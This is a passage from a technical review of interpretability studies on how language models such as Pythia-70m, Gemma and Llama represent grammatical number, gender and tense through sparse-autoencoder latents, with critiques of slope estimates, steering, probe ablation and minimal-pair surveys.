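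Slopes poorly predicted the size of these effects. In one search within relative clauses, they identified 0:mlp:134 as the only important plural latent in the first MLP, but swaps later showed that 0:mlp:47 and 0:mlp:829 also had strong effects there. Marks and colleagues had also found slope estimates least reliable in the first layers. Circuits identified using slopes may therefore be missing some latents that represent a noun's number.

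### Paths from the noun to the verb

The paths in Pythia-70m differ in how many times information moves from one token to another. In "The man that the dog", the next verb agrees with the last word, "dog", so information about the subject doesn't have to move. This is the direct path. Plural latents at "dog" influence verb latents at the same position, including several in the fifth layer's MLP that the other structures don't use.

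When a prepositional phrase or relative clause separates the subject from the verb, the model uses both a one-hop path and a two-hop path. In the one-hop path, attention carries the subject's number directly to the last word before the verb. One attention head in the last layer accounts for 56% of the effect of latent 0:mlp:134 on latent 5:attn:966.

The two-hop path goes through the word after the subject, such as "that" or "in". Attention first brings the subject's number to this word, where 2:attn:4007 is stronger after plural subjects and 2:attn:1119 is stronger after singular ones. These latents have opposite effects on 4:attn:429 at the last word, which promotes plural verbs. Plural subjects act partly by suppressing 2:attn:1119, which would otherwise suppress 4:attn:429.

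The two-hop path can interfere with the direct one. In prompts with long relative clauses, 4:attn:429 is active on every word of the clause when the main subject is plural. It therefore promotes a plural verb even after "The lawyers that the minister", where the next verb should agree with "minister". When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed it from the last word of such prompts, the preference for singular verbs increased. The model makes this kind of error more often when the distracting noun is plural, which is consistent with the path promoting plural verbs more effectively than singular ones.

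Grammatical number is easy to follow along these paths. In the relative-clause prompts, a single latent inside one attention head carried more than half of the effect for about 54% of the connections. But the paths don't explain how the model finds the subject. A comparison between vectors called queries and keys determines which earlier token an attention head reads, so a latent for "subject of this verb" might be expected there. In the head that contributes most to the one-hop path, ablating individual query and key latents weakened the connection by more than half for 11.0% of them, compared with 11.6% of random directions. The dictionary isolated this information no better than chance, so the study offers no evidence that syntactic role is localised.

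### A latent that can change the verb but usually doesn't

Latent 4:mlp:961, in the fifth layer's MLP, at first looked like a good candidate for encoding long-distance agreement. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set it to a high value at the last word of prompts like "The man that the dog sees", plural verbs became more likely across their whole list.

Without intervention, the latent's strength follows the number of the noun inside the relative clause, so it is high in "The man that the dogs see" and low in "The men that the dog sees". The main subject, which should determine the number of the next verb, has no comparable influence. The model can respond to this latent with a plural verb, but doesn't use it for agreement with the main subject.

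Swapping the latent's values between prompts would have revealed this. Suppose 4:mlp:961 has a strength of 3 at the end of both "The man that the dogs see" and "The men that the dogs see". Swapping the two values changes nothing, so the effect is zero. Steering instead gives the latent a value it would not have had, so it tests what later layers can respond to. Antverg and Belinkov's shifts of neurons have the same limitation.

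To show that the model uses a latent for long-distance agreement, an experiment must therefore establish both that the latent's normal activation depends on the number of the main subject and that changing the activation within its normal range changes the verb. The 4:mlp:961 latent strongly promotes plural verbs when an experimenter sets its activation, but it fails the first condition because its normal activation follows the noun inside the clause. Some of Pythia's plural-noun latents fail the second because changing them doesn't affect the verb.

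### Plural as the marked number

Linguists distinguish two ways to encode a contrast like number. A binary encoding marks both singular and plural, while a privative encoding marks only one, so the absence of a mark implies the other. English spelling is largely privative, because "dogs" has an ending and "dog" has none.

Nouns in Pythia-70m seem to follow the same pattern. On the two shorter kinds of relative-clause prompt and the prepositional phrases, every important latent for noun number was stronger on plural nouns. Latents that were stronger on singular nouns appeared only with the long relative clauses. Solinsky and Pakhomov then searched the embeddings of two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, and found one singular latent, in Llama. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, by contrast, singular and plural each had a unit.

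For verbs, by contrast, the unembedding dictionary has one latent for singular forms, wu:3016, and another for plural forms, wu:2871, which also promotes forms in other languages, such as the French "sont". By default, wu:3016 is active where a verb should come next. In every dataset, the most important effect of a plural subject was to suppress it, so the model produces a singular verb unless it has evidence for a plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov could not tell what activates wu:3016.

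The lack of singular noun latents could partly come from the autoencoder. A dictionary needs only one latent to describe a two-way contrast, because its fixed offset can represent one of the values. If singular nouns are at −1 on some axis and plural nouns at +1, an offset of −1 turns these into 0 and 2, and training for sparsity favours assigning zero to the more common value. To tell a privative encoding from a binary one, we also need to know where words without number fall. They should be close to singular nouns if the encoding is privative, and between singular and plural nouns if it is binary.

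Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, provide that comparison without an autoencoder. They reduced the main route for agreement in Pythia-1b to 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They are highly active on plural subjects, but about as active on singular subjects as on words that aren't nouns, as a privative encoding predicts. Choosing the neurons involved some manual judgement, but the circuit also works on sentences that weren't used to find it. When Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's values with those from a sentence whose subject had the other number, the verb preference moved 83% of the way towards that sentence's preference on the original prompts, and 82% on natural sentences from Wikipedia.

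The attention head in this circuit also gives the clearest evidence that number can be localised in the model itself. Changing a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output affected the verb as much as changing the whole output, and changing the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. One latent could in principle match that direction, even if a particular dictionary doesn't contain such a latent. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number, so this circuit isn't the only route.

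### Plural latents in three models

Solinsky and Pakhomov used Matryoshka autoencoders for the embeddings of all three models. Chanin and colleagues tested this nested design on parts of speech. The table gives each important latent's strength towards the singular, then towards the plural. A dash means that neither exceeded 0.2.

| Model | Latent | Across a prepositional phrase | Across a relative clause | Within a relative clause |
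|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | we:440 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |
| | we:936 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.15 | – |
| | we:1121 | – | – | 0.33 / 0.32 |
| | we:5548 (singular) | – | – | 0.32 / 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2b | we:533 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| | we:18 | – | 0.34 / 0.03 | 0.64 / −0.04 |
| | we:2645 | – | 0.22 / 0.01 | – |
| Pythia-70m | we:97 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
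| | we:108 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.56 / 0.04 |
| | we:365 | 0.51 / 0.12 | 0.55 / 0.11 | 0.62 / 0.07 |
| | we:1173 | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.10 |
| | four others (three within a clause) | 0.20–0.44 / 0.05–0.09 | 0.20–0.45 / 0.03–0.08 | 0.26–0.42 / 0.01–0.05 |

In Gemma and Llama, one latent has the greatest effect in every structure, and one or two weaker latents also contribute in most of them. In Gemma, the dominant latent has a strength of 1.10 within relative clauses, which means that the swap made the plural prompts slightly more singular than the singular prompts themselves. Pythia has eight important latents for two of the structures and seven for the third, and several of them have similar strengths.

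In Pythia, the nouns on which we:108 is strongest mostly refer to people and organisations, such as "farmers", "women" and "companies". Those for we:1173 mostly refer to objects, such as "lamps", "trucks" and "screws", and those for we:365 relate to art, religion and communication, such as "poems", "saints" and "journalists". Pythia might therefore use different plural latents for nouns with different meanings, much as *Tokenized SAEs* suggests for less common words in general.

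Pythia can't be using one latent for each kind of noun, because the latents' strengths would then add up to about 1. Across a relative clause, the eight strengths add up to 3.60, far more than the whole difference between the prompts. In that structure, the latent for objects also has the same strength towards the singular as the latent for people, 0.53, although the subjects in these prompts are mostly people, judging by the examples. A typical plural subject must be affected by several of these latents, and their effects must overlap.

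One possible reason is that the latents share a direction. In the paper's notation, a latent's strength is the projection of the activation onto the latent's direction. Suppose the model marks a plural noun by adding 3 units along a single direction, and a latent's direction is at 45 degrees to it. The latent's strength is then 3 × 0.71 ≈ 2.1 higher on plural nouns. Subtracting 2.1 along the latent's direction removes 2.1 × 0.71 ≈ 1.5 of the 3 units, or half of the plural mark. Any number of latents at the same angle would each remove about half of the mark in this way, although the model has only one plural direction. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some latents that should be one. In the first MLP, for example, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 have almost the same connections to everything that follows.

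A shared direction doesn't explain why the strengths towards the plural add up to only 0.79. That difference would make sense if Pythia defaulted to a singular verb unless most of the plural mark was present. Removing part of the mark would then often restore a singular verb, while adding the same part to a singular noun would rarely produce a plural one. Researchers could test how much each explanation contributes by removing the direction that the eight latents share and checking whether what remains of each still affects the verb.

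The same reasoning helps with Llama, where adding the plural latent we:440 works better than removing it. This need not count against a privative encoding, even though the usual advantage of removal was part of the argument for one. If a model had exactly one plural mark, adding it to a singular noun should be as effective as removing it from a plural noun, and the strengths of we:440 within relative clauses, 0.88 and 0.96, are close to this prediction. A large advantage for removal suggests several marks or a high threshold, but a privative encoding requires neither. The absence of singular latents and Yao's comparison with other words are better evidence for a privative encoding than the advantage of removal.

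### Whether larger models localise number more

Solinsky and Pakhomov take the smaller number of latents in Gemma and Llama as an encouraging sign that representations become simpler as models grow. One plural latent does dominate in strength in each of these two larger models. But the trend rests on only three models, which differ in family, training text and vocabulary as well as size. Llama is about four times the size of Gemma but has no fewer important latents, with one more for prepositional phrases and one more within relative clauses.

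The dictionaries also differ in width. Gemma's has 16,384 latents, Llama's has 32,768, and the Matryoshka dictionaries for Pythia's sublayers have 8,192, though the paper's appendix gives larger figures for sublayers. The larger models have fewer plural latents, whereas width alone would predict more, because a wider dictionary has more room to split "plural" by meaning. Relative to the length of the activation vectors, however, Pythia's dictionaries are wider than Llama's, with 16 latents per coordinate compared with 8. Pythia's whole vocabulary also has to fit into vectors of 512 numbers, so the directions of its latents are likely to overlap more, and more of them could pass the threshold of 0.2 because of a shared plural component.

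Solinsky and Pakhomov's search method is unlikely to explain the difference. Their slope-based filter missed some important latents in the larger models, so they tested every latent in those models' embedding dictionaries directly. They did the same for Pythia and found no important latents that the filter had missed. But they trained no autoencoders on the later layers of Gemma or Llama for this comparison, so their evidence for the simpler pattern covers only embeddings.

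The amount of training matters as well as size. Yao and colleagues followed ten training runs of Pythia-410m and counted the neurons at the subject needed to reproduce at least half of the effect on the verb. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, at first using many neurons. In most runs the neuron count then fell while accuracy stayed roughly the same. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in how compactly they represent number, even if they choose verbs equally well. A fair test of the effect of size would compare models from one family, each with several training runs and with dictionaries of the same relative width.

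Solinsky and Pakhomov's longer prompts have eleven tokens, with extra adverbs, adjectives and other material inside the relative clause. For these, their method found so many important latents in Pythia that they could not draw the circuit. The plural latent we:1173 still had a strong effect, and all the important latents were at the subject, the word after it or the last word, as in the shorter prompts. The longer sentences therefore added latents but no new steps to the path. It is unclear how many of these latents are duplicates and how many have separate functions in harder sentences. The comparison with Gemma and Llama used only the shorter prompts, so agreement in those models may also depend on more than their single dominant latents when the subject is further from the verb.

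## Number, gender and tense across languages

One of the latents that promote plural verbs in Pythia-70m also promotes the French "sont", although the experiments on that model used only English prompts. Stańczak and colleagues found that languages share neurons. If they also share latents, a shared plural latent can't just be responding to a final "s".

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for latents shared across languages in two models of about 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B's training text is over 90% English, whereas Aya-23-8B was built for 23 languages. The labelled text came from Universal Dependencies treebanks in the same 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Turkish.

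### Finding the latents that a probe depends on

For each model, Brinkmann's team trained an autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 16, halfway through the model. Each dictionary has eight latents per coordinate, or 32,768 in total. The team used gated autoencoders, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is and so avoid the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. They then looked for important latents in three steps:

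1. Train a linear probe on the raw activations for each combination of grammatical feature and language, such as gender in Spanish. The team kept only features that the treebanks mark in at least six languages.
2. Estimate each latent's effect on the probe's output, using the slope method that Marks and colleagues used for agreement circuits.
3. Keep the 32 latents with the largest effects and compare these sets across languages.

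Step 2 measures effects on the probe, which may rely on latents that the model doesn't use.

The team also added up each latent's activations across all tokens in a sentence and gave the probe the totals, so it could learn that a sentence contains something feminine but not which word is feminine. These totals grow with sentence length. A latent with an activation of 1 on every token would total 8 in a sentence of eight tokens and 30 in a sentence of thirty, and the longer sentence is more likely to contain a feminine noun, a plural or a past tense. Unless the sentences are matched for length, such a latent could help the probe detect almost any feature in any language.

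### How much the languages share

A few latents account for most of the effect on each probe, and many others have small effects. For the same grammatical feature, the sets of 32 latents for different languages overlap by up to 50%. Overlap is the number of latents that the sets have in common divided by the number that appear in any of them, so for two languages 50% means that about 21 of the 32 are the same. Two random sets of 32 would almost never share a latent.

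The overlap in latents between languages is larger for features that many languages mark, such as number. The model trained mostly on English shares latents across languages about as much as the one built for many languages, apart from a few exceptions such as negation. Latent 22860 is among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

Fixing the size of the sets at 32 makes the overlap hard to interpret. Suppose only ten latents matter for the past tense and two languages share all ten. If the other 22 latents in each set have little influence and differ between the languages, the overlap is 10/54, or about 19%, even though the languages share every latent that matters. The fixed size also means that the study can't show how many latents a feature needs. It does show that most features have several latents that are influential in nearly all the languages, so the shared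 part looks more like a compact group than a single latent.

The first version of *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) shows texts that activate two of the shared latents in Llama. Latent 31536 responds to plural nouns and latent 10710 to the past tense. The examples for the plural latent include the Finnish "taiteilijat" (artists), which has the ending "-t", and the Indonesian "lelaki-lelaki" (men), which repeats the whole noun. No single ending could explain both, and Finnish was not among the 23 languages. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the latent fails to activate on a plural.

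The dictionaries may exaggerate the sharing. Brinkmann and colleagues trained both autoencoders on mostly English text, so training did little to encourage a latent for, say, a purely Turkish plural. They checked the quality of the Llama autoencoder by replacing the model's activations with reconstructions and measuring how much of its predictive ability survived, on a scale where 0 is the result of setting the activations to zero and 1 is the original model. The score was 0.93 for English and French, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese, so the dictionary loses more information in Turkish and Chinese, which could include features specific to those languages. The shared latents are still informative about the model, because a direction learned mostly from English could help a Turkish probe only if Turkish activations also varied along it.

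### Removing the shared latents

To test how much the probes depend on sharing, Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every latent that was in the top 32 for at least two languages. The average performance of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. They then ablated only the most multilingual quarter of these latents, and performance fell to 64%. The other three quarters therefore made a difference of only three points. (The first version gave 67% for the smaller group, a difference of six points.)

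This fits the idea that a small shared group of latents carries most of the information the probes use. But the team ranked latents by both the number of languages in which they matter and the average strength of their effect. The top quarter therefore favours strong latents, and some of its advantage could come from their strength rather than from their being multilingual. A fairer comparison would remove equally strong latents that matter in only one language.

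On the paper's project page, Brinkmann and colleagues write that the ablation reduces the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties such as subject-verb agreement to near chance. The paper's experiment, however, measured the probes' performance. If the team chose latents for their effect on a probe, removing them was bound to hurt that probe, whether or not the model uses them to choose a verb.

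### Why singular and masculine overlap

Different grammatical features also share latents. The multilingual latents for two values, such as "past" and "plural", overlap by 13.9% on average, with a spread of ±10.7 points, presumably the standard deviation. Those for singular and masculine overlap by 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words that express number and gender together, such as the French "il" (he), whose form changes if either changes.

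Italian adjectives show how gender and number could share latents. "Red" is "rosso" (masculine singular), "rossa" (feminine singular), "rossi" (masculine plural) or "rosse" (feminine plural). If a sparse autoencoder had one latent for each ending, the "-o" and "-i" latents would be evidence for masculine, and the "-o" and "-a" latents would be evidence for singular. Gender and number would each be distributed over a pair of latents, with no latent for masculine or singular alone. The two pairs would have one latent in common out of three, an overlap of 33%. If masculine and singular each had their own latent, the overlap would be zero.

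In this example masculine also overlaps with plural by 33%, because "-i" marks both. If endings like these explain the whole 40.6%, masculine and plural should overlap about as much as masculine and singular do. A much smaller overlap would suggest another cause. One could be that singular and masculine words are both very common. Since the probes work on whole sentences, many sentences will contain both features even when no single word expresses both.

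### Steering a translation

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether shared latents affect what Llama writes. For each of tense, gender and number, they picked one shared latent by hand because its activations were easy to interpret. They gave the model two example translations and a new sentence. At the last token of each generation step only, they set the latent to a multiple of its highest activation in 20 million tokens of ordinary text. The languages were English, French and German, plus Turkish for tense and number (Turkish has no grammatical gender).

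Their examples from natural text show what success looks like:

- Raising a past-tense latent during a translation from Turkish changed "is showing" to "showed".
- Raising a feminine latent during a translation into German changed "er" (he) to "sie" (she), and the deputy prime minister in the sentence became "Premierministerin", the feminine form.
- Raising a singular latent during a translation from French into Spanish changed "dinosaurios" to "un dinosaurio", and the verbs "tienen" and "pueden" became "tiene" and "puede".

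The German and Spanish changes affect several words, so the latents do more than promote one token. The Turkish example is less clean because steering also changed the source of the smoke in the sentence, from the chimney of a plant to a reactor.

To measure success, the team fed each translation back into the unaltered model and checked whether the probe's prediction had changed, for example from present to past. This is a better test than the ablation because the latent is not altered in the second run, so any change must come from the text. The team used 64 examples per setting and present the success rates for tense, gender and number as bar charts without printed values. They report that one latent is often enough, though often not for some concepts.

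They also report that steering seldom changed the other grammatical features. They measure this as the share of translations for which no other probe's output changed, so a translation that steering didn't affect at all counts as a perfect result. The low interference is therefore impressive only where the success rate is high.

Steering also had more obvious side effects. Some outputs were nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly, and the team had to tune the strength for each feature and language. The strength usually had to exceed any activation the latent reaches in ordinary text, so success doesn't show that the model normally uses the latent this way. The same was true of latent 4:mlp:961 in Pythia. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that some latents with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the model's output. They suggest that representing a feature may differ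 from producing it.

The results provide little evidence about how many latents the model needs. According to the first version, the team steered one latent at a time because the results of steering several depended heavily on which latents were combined and how strongly each was steered. When steering one latent failed, the grammatical feature may have been distributed across several latents, or the team may have chosen the wrong latent.

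There is also evidence on tense that doesn't depend on choosing a latent. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. They found orthogonal directions in the residual stream for tense and for aspect (the difference between "walks" and "is walking"), and steered both in three generation tasks. A model can therefore have its own directions for tense, regardless of how a particular sparse autoencoder represents them.

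### Grammatical gender and the gender of people

Brinkmann and colleagues wrote sentences about people to test gender. After "When Sam was at the park" the next word should be "he", and after "When Sarah was at the park" it should be "she". The French and German versions also use names. A model could pass this test with a latent for male or female people, which would encode meaning more than grammar. A test of grammatical gender would need nouns such as the Spanish "casa", whose gender is unrelated to their meaning.

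Nouns for objects often differ in gender between languages. "Bridge" is feminine in German ("die Brücke") and masculine in French ("le pont"), so a latent shared across languages can't assign one gender to the concept of a bridge. The model first has to find the gender of the particular word. It could then use a shared latent to make articles and adjectives agree with that word, which would explain why latent 22860 matters in all 15 languages. But the latent might also matter because all of those languages have words for men and women.

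*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) found linear directions for gender in Spanish and French, but notes that these may partly reflect the masculine–feminine system the two languages share. It cites earlier work in which gender information transferred best between languages with similar gender categories, while language family mattered less. A language with a different gender system would be a harder test for a shared latent, such as Dutch, which separates neuter nouns from a "common" gender that combines masculine and feminine.

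### Latents for endings in one language

A model that uses the same plural latent across languages also needs information about which language it is writing to choose between the English "-s" and the Turkish "-ler". Separate latents may represent the language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found latents in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that are much more active in one language than in others. A Spanish latent activates more strongly on a French or Korean noun when the noun follows Spanish text, so it responds to context as well as to the word. In principle, a plural latent and a Spanish latent could jointly determine the ending.

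In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the two main French latents together harmed the model's predictions of French text more than the sum of their separate effects. In Spanish and Japanese text, the effects were additive. If latents for a grammatical feature interact as the French ones did, ablating them one at a time would understate their importance.

Other latents respond to the endings of a single language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, in 15 languages. They kept a latent if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language. This left 540 of about two million latents. Two of them, numbers 40052 and 97322 in layer 13, are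 active on Russian endings that mark case, number, gender and tense. Some Korean latents in the earliest layers respond to particles that mark the subject or object, and by layer 9 others respond to verb endings for tense or politeness.

The search was bound to favour broad latents, so the Russian latents are weak evidence that one latent encodes four grammatical features. The search would have discarded a latent for the genitive plural alone, because such a latent would rarely be active on more than a tenth of Russian tokens. The Russian latents could represent little more than "this is a Russian ending", and the dictionary could also contain narrower latents for each case.

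The search also excluded latents that several languages use equally, which are the ones Brinkmann and colleagues found, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Andrylie and colleagues searched separately for shared latents and found 503. Those common to nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, while latents for one language were mostly in the middle and late layers. Brinkmann's team studied only the middle layer of their models, and might have found less sharing closer to the output.

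GPT-4.1 labelled these latents using the 40 examples on which each was most active. When another model used the labels to predict where a latent would be active, its median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels can also miss contexts where a latent is only weakly active, and "specific to a language" only describes how often a latent is active. Latent 97688 in layer 10 counts as specific to Turkish but is also active on verb endings common in Romance languages such as Spanish.

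### Endings with one meaning and endings with several

Turkish and Russian both mark number and case on nouns, but they do it differently:

| Meaning | Turkish | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| law | kanun | zakon |
| laws | kanun-lar | zakon-y |
| to the law | kanun-a | zakon-u |
| to the laws | kanun-lar-a | zakon-am |

Turkish has separate suffixes for the plural and the dative case, a pattern called agglutinative, and its word for "to the laws" contains both. Russian endings are called fusional because one ending can mark both number and case. For example, "-am" marks the dative plural but contains neither the plural "-y" nor the dative singular "-u". A dictionary with one latent per ending would have a Turkish latent that is active on every plural, but it would need a separate Russian latent for each combination of number and case. Number would then be localised in Turkish and distributed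 in Russian, even if the model treats number alike in both languages at a deeper level.

The best evidence on fused forms comes from German, though not from an autoencoder. German definite articles depend on both gender and case, and the same article appears in several places:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| neuter | das | das | dem | des |
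| feminine | die | die | der | der |

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied how six models choose between German definite articles. For each swap, such as "die" to "der" in the nominative, they computed how the model's weights would have to change to make the other article more likely. They then trained a small network to summarise these changes as a single direction, and included sentences with other combinations of gender and case as examples where nothing should change.

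The direction for this swap made "der" more likely in the feminine dative and genitive in five of the six models. The exception was the largest, a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters. A direction that changed feminine to masculine in general should instead make "dem" replace "der" in the feminine dative. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the word "der" itself as well as about gender and case.

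Drechsel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the 1,000 weights that matter most for each swap. Among swaps between the same two articles, the most similar pair shared 75% to 90% of these weights, averaged over the models, even when one swap changed gender and the other changed case. The figure was 38.9% in a control group of swaps between different articles.

This is weaker evidence against separate gender and case latents than it may seem. Two swaps that both make "der" more likely will probably both change weights that help to produce that word, however the model arrived at it. The changes in probability were also mostly below one percentage point, because the team kept them small enough not to damage the model. A model could represent gender and case separately in its middle layers and combine them only when it predicts the article.

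There is less evidence for agglutinative languages. Andrylie and colleagues found latents for Turkish suffixes at several depths, but their search is biased towards broad latents in Turkish as much as in Russian. Their labels also don't reliably distinguish agglutinative from fusional endings, since the summary for Italian describes its word endings as both agglutinative and inflectional, when they are fusional. Brinkmann and colleagues included both Turkish and Russian, but they calculated the overlap between grammatical features from latents pooled across languages. Calculating it separately for each language would be more informative, because if fused endings cause the overlap, the latents for plural and dative should overlap more in Russian than in Turkish.

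Such a comparison would have to control for how a model splits words. According to *Morpheus* (2026), a single Turkish root can have hundreds of forms, and standard tokenisers split them by the statistics of their training text rather than at suffix boundaries. If a tokeniser splits "kanunlara" into "kanunl" and "ara", no token corresponds to the plural suffix, and a latent at "ara" might respond to plural and dative together for that reason alone. Researchers could avoid the problem by using only words that the tokeniser splits at suffix boundaries.

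## Minimal-pair surveys and the encoding of syntactic structure

Annotators can mark number, gender and tense on individual words, but passives and relative clauses are properties of whole phrases, and often no single word carries them. To find latents for such a construction, researchers compare sentences that contain it with almost identical sentences that don't. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did this for 145 linguistic phenomena in Llama-3.1-8B, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, using a separate autoencoder for each of the model's 32 layers.

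### Pairing sentences and scoring latents

Each phenomenon has 50 pairs. The second sentence of a pair differs from the first only in the smallest unit that creates the phenomenon, so "is eaten" becomes "eats", and "My grandmother was a nurse" becomes "My grandmother worked as a nurse". The team wrote five pairs by hand, used a language model to expand them to 50, and corrected the results.

The second sentence in each pair should be grammatical and keep the meaning of the first, but some are ungrammatical. One pair for verbal suffixes is "He was able to stabilize the situation" and "He was able to stable the situation". A latent for verbs in general would separate these two sentences just as well as a latent for "-ize" would.

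Two probabilities measure how closely a latent follows the phenomenon:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P(Z^{+}=1 \mid Z^{-}=0), \qquad \mathrm{PN} = P(Z^{-}=0 \mid Z^{+}=1).$$

Here $Z^{+}$ is 1 if the latent is on in the sentence with the phenomenon, and $Z^{-}$ is 1 if it is on in the other sentence. PS (sufficiency) is low if the latent is off in many sentences with the phenomenon, and PN (necessity) is low if it is often on in sentences without it. The final score is the harmonic mean of PS and PN. A latent counts as on if it reaches its median activation. Since most latents are inactive on most sentences, that median is usually zero, and "on" presumably just means "active".

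Suppose that, in 40 of 50 pairs, a latent is on in the sentence with a passive, and that in four of those 40 it is also on in the sentence without one. In the other ten pairs it is off in both sentences. Then PS is 36/46, or 0.78, PN is 36/40, or 0.90, and the score is 0.84.

In each layer, Jing and colleagues ranked the latents by this score and gave the top ten to GPT-4o, which judged from their activations whether each one represented the phenomenon. Three linguists checked 290 candidates and agreed with GPT-4o on 279 of them. GPT-4o had rejected 160 of the candidates, so a latent can score well without seeming to represent the phenomenon.

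### Morphology and syntax by language and layer

The table gives average scores for the selected latents, followed by their average maximum activation in four layers:

| Level | Language | PS | PN | Score | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| morphology | English | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 1.89 |
| morphology | Chinese | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 1.36 |
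| syntax | English | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 2.59 |
| syntax | Chinese | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 3.37 |

PN is higher than PS in every row. The selected latents are usually off when the phenomenon is absent, but they miss many cases where it is present (about a fifth for English syntax). A latent that covers only one form of a construction would produce this pattern.

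Chinese has both the highest score (syntax) and the lowest (morphology). Marker words might explain this. The Chinese constructions include the causative, which often contains the verb "shi" (make), and a latent for that word would score well. The morphological phenomena include reduplication, as in "liangliang" (shiny), which is marked only by a repeated syllable.

Activations grow with depth, but this is weak evidence that later layers represent grammar more strongly. Between layers 8 and 30, they grow by a factor of five to seven in all four rows, and by about as much for semantics and pragmatics. Residual stream vectors also tend to get longer with depth, because each layer adds to them.

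A separate analysis of 50 English sentences ranked the phenomena within each layer. Past tense, plural nouns, linking verbs and passives ranked highest in layers 0 to 2. Relative clauses, cleft sentences ("it was John who left") and inverted questions ranked highest in layers 3 to 8, and pragmatic and semantic phenomena such as politeness and metaphor dominated the later layers. Passives may appear so early because a latent for participles is enough to separate "is eaten" from "eats".

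English and Chinese shared fewer latents for morphology and syntax than for meaning, and fewer in the last 16 layers than in the first 16. The comparison used 24 matched phenomena, only two of which were morphological. We would expect low overlap in syntax if the top latents respond to marker words, which differ between the two languages.

The best evidence that single latents encode grammar comes from a check on three English phenomena. The past-tense latent was active on all 80 sentences with a past tense and on none with "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". The latent for intransitive verbs was active on 74 of 80 sentences with such verbs and on none with transitive, linking or modal verbs. This is striking because no ending marks a verb as intransitive. But verbs like "sleep" are almost always intransitive, so the latent could be responding to a class of words rather than to the construction.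 Pairs such as "the boy eats" and "the boy eats rice" would test this. Nothing up to "eats" shows whether an object will follow, so a latent for the construction itself could not activate until the next word.

### Checking latents by intervention

To test whether the latents affect what Llama writes, Jing and colleagues set them to 10 or to 0 while the model generated text. GPT-4o then compared the output with ordinary output and judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. As a control, they did the same with random latents from the same layer. The figures are the percentage of comparisons with the intended change:

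| Phenomenon | Set to 10 | Random latents set to 10 | Set to 0 | Random latents set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| past tense (layer 8) | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| linking verb (layer 18) | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |

Only raising the linking-verb latent had a clear effect. Each condition had 50 comparisons, so the differences for ablation amount to two outputs for past tense and four for linking verbs. A value of 10 is extreme, since the average maximum for English morphology in layer 8 is 0.35. Raising the past-tense latent produced near-nonsense containing many past forms.

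Jing and colleagues suggest that ablation does little because other latents for the same phenomenon compensate. If so, changing several at once should have a much larger effect. They tried this with up to four latents each for politeness and simile, but the effect was only slightly larger. They report no such test for grammar. Alternatively, the model may not rely on the selected latents, as with the adjective latent that Menon and colleagues found in a small artificial grammar.

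### Why a search for the best latent favours localised answers

A search that ranks latents always puts one at the top, whether it represents the whole phenomenon or a small part of it. Suppose that 50 pairs test relative clauses, 30 with "who", 12 with "which" and 8 with "that", and that the dictionary has a latent for each word but none for relative clauses. If the "who" latent is off in the second sentence of every pair, its PS is 0.6, its PN is 1 and its score is 0.75, the average that Jing and colleagues report for English morphology. If 45 of the pairs used "who", the score would be 0.95. In both cases the search would report a relative-clause latent, although the construction is distributed over three latents.

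Latents that respond to particular words often look like latents for something more general. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the supposed reasoning latents had on average 40% to 71% of their activation on 30 tokens. A search for grammatical latents could likewise mistake word latents for grammatical ones.

Such a survey can still show that some latent separates the pairs, and in which layers. To show that the phenomenon is localised, it would have to compare the best single latent with the best groups of two, four or eight, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons. The comparison should also use new pairs with different marker words, because choosing the best of many thousands of latents on 50 pairs inflates that latent's score.

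### Binding a word to a role

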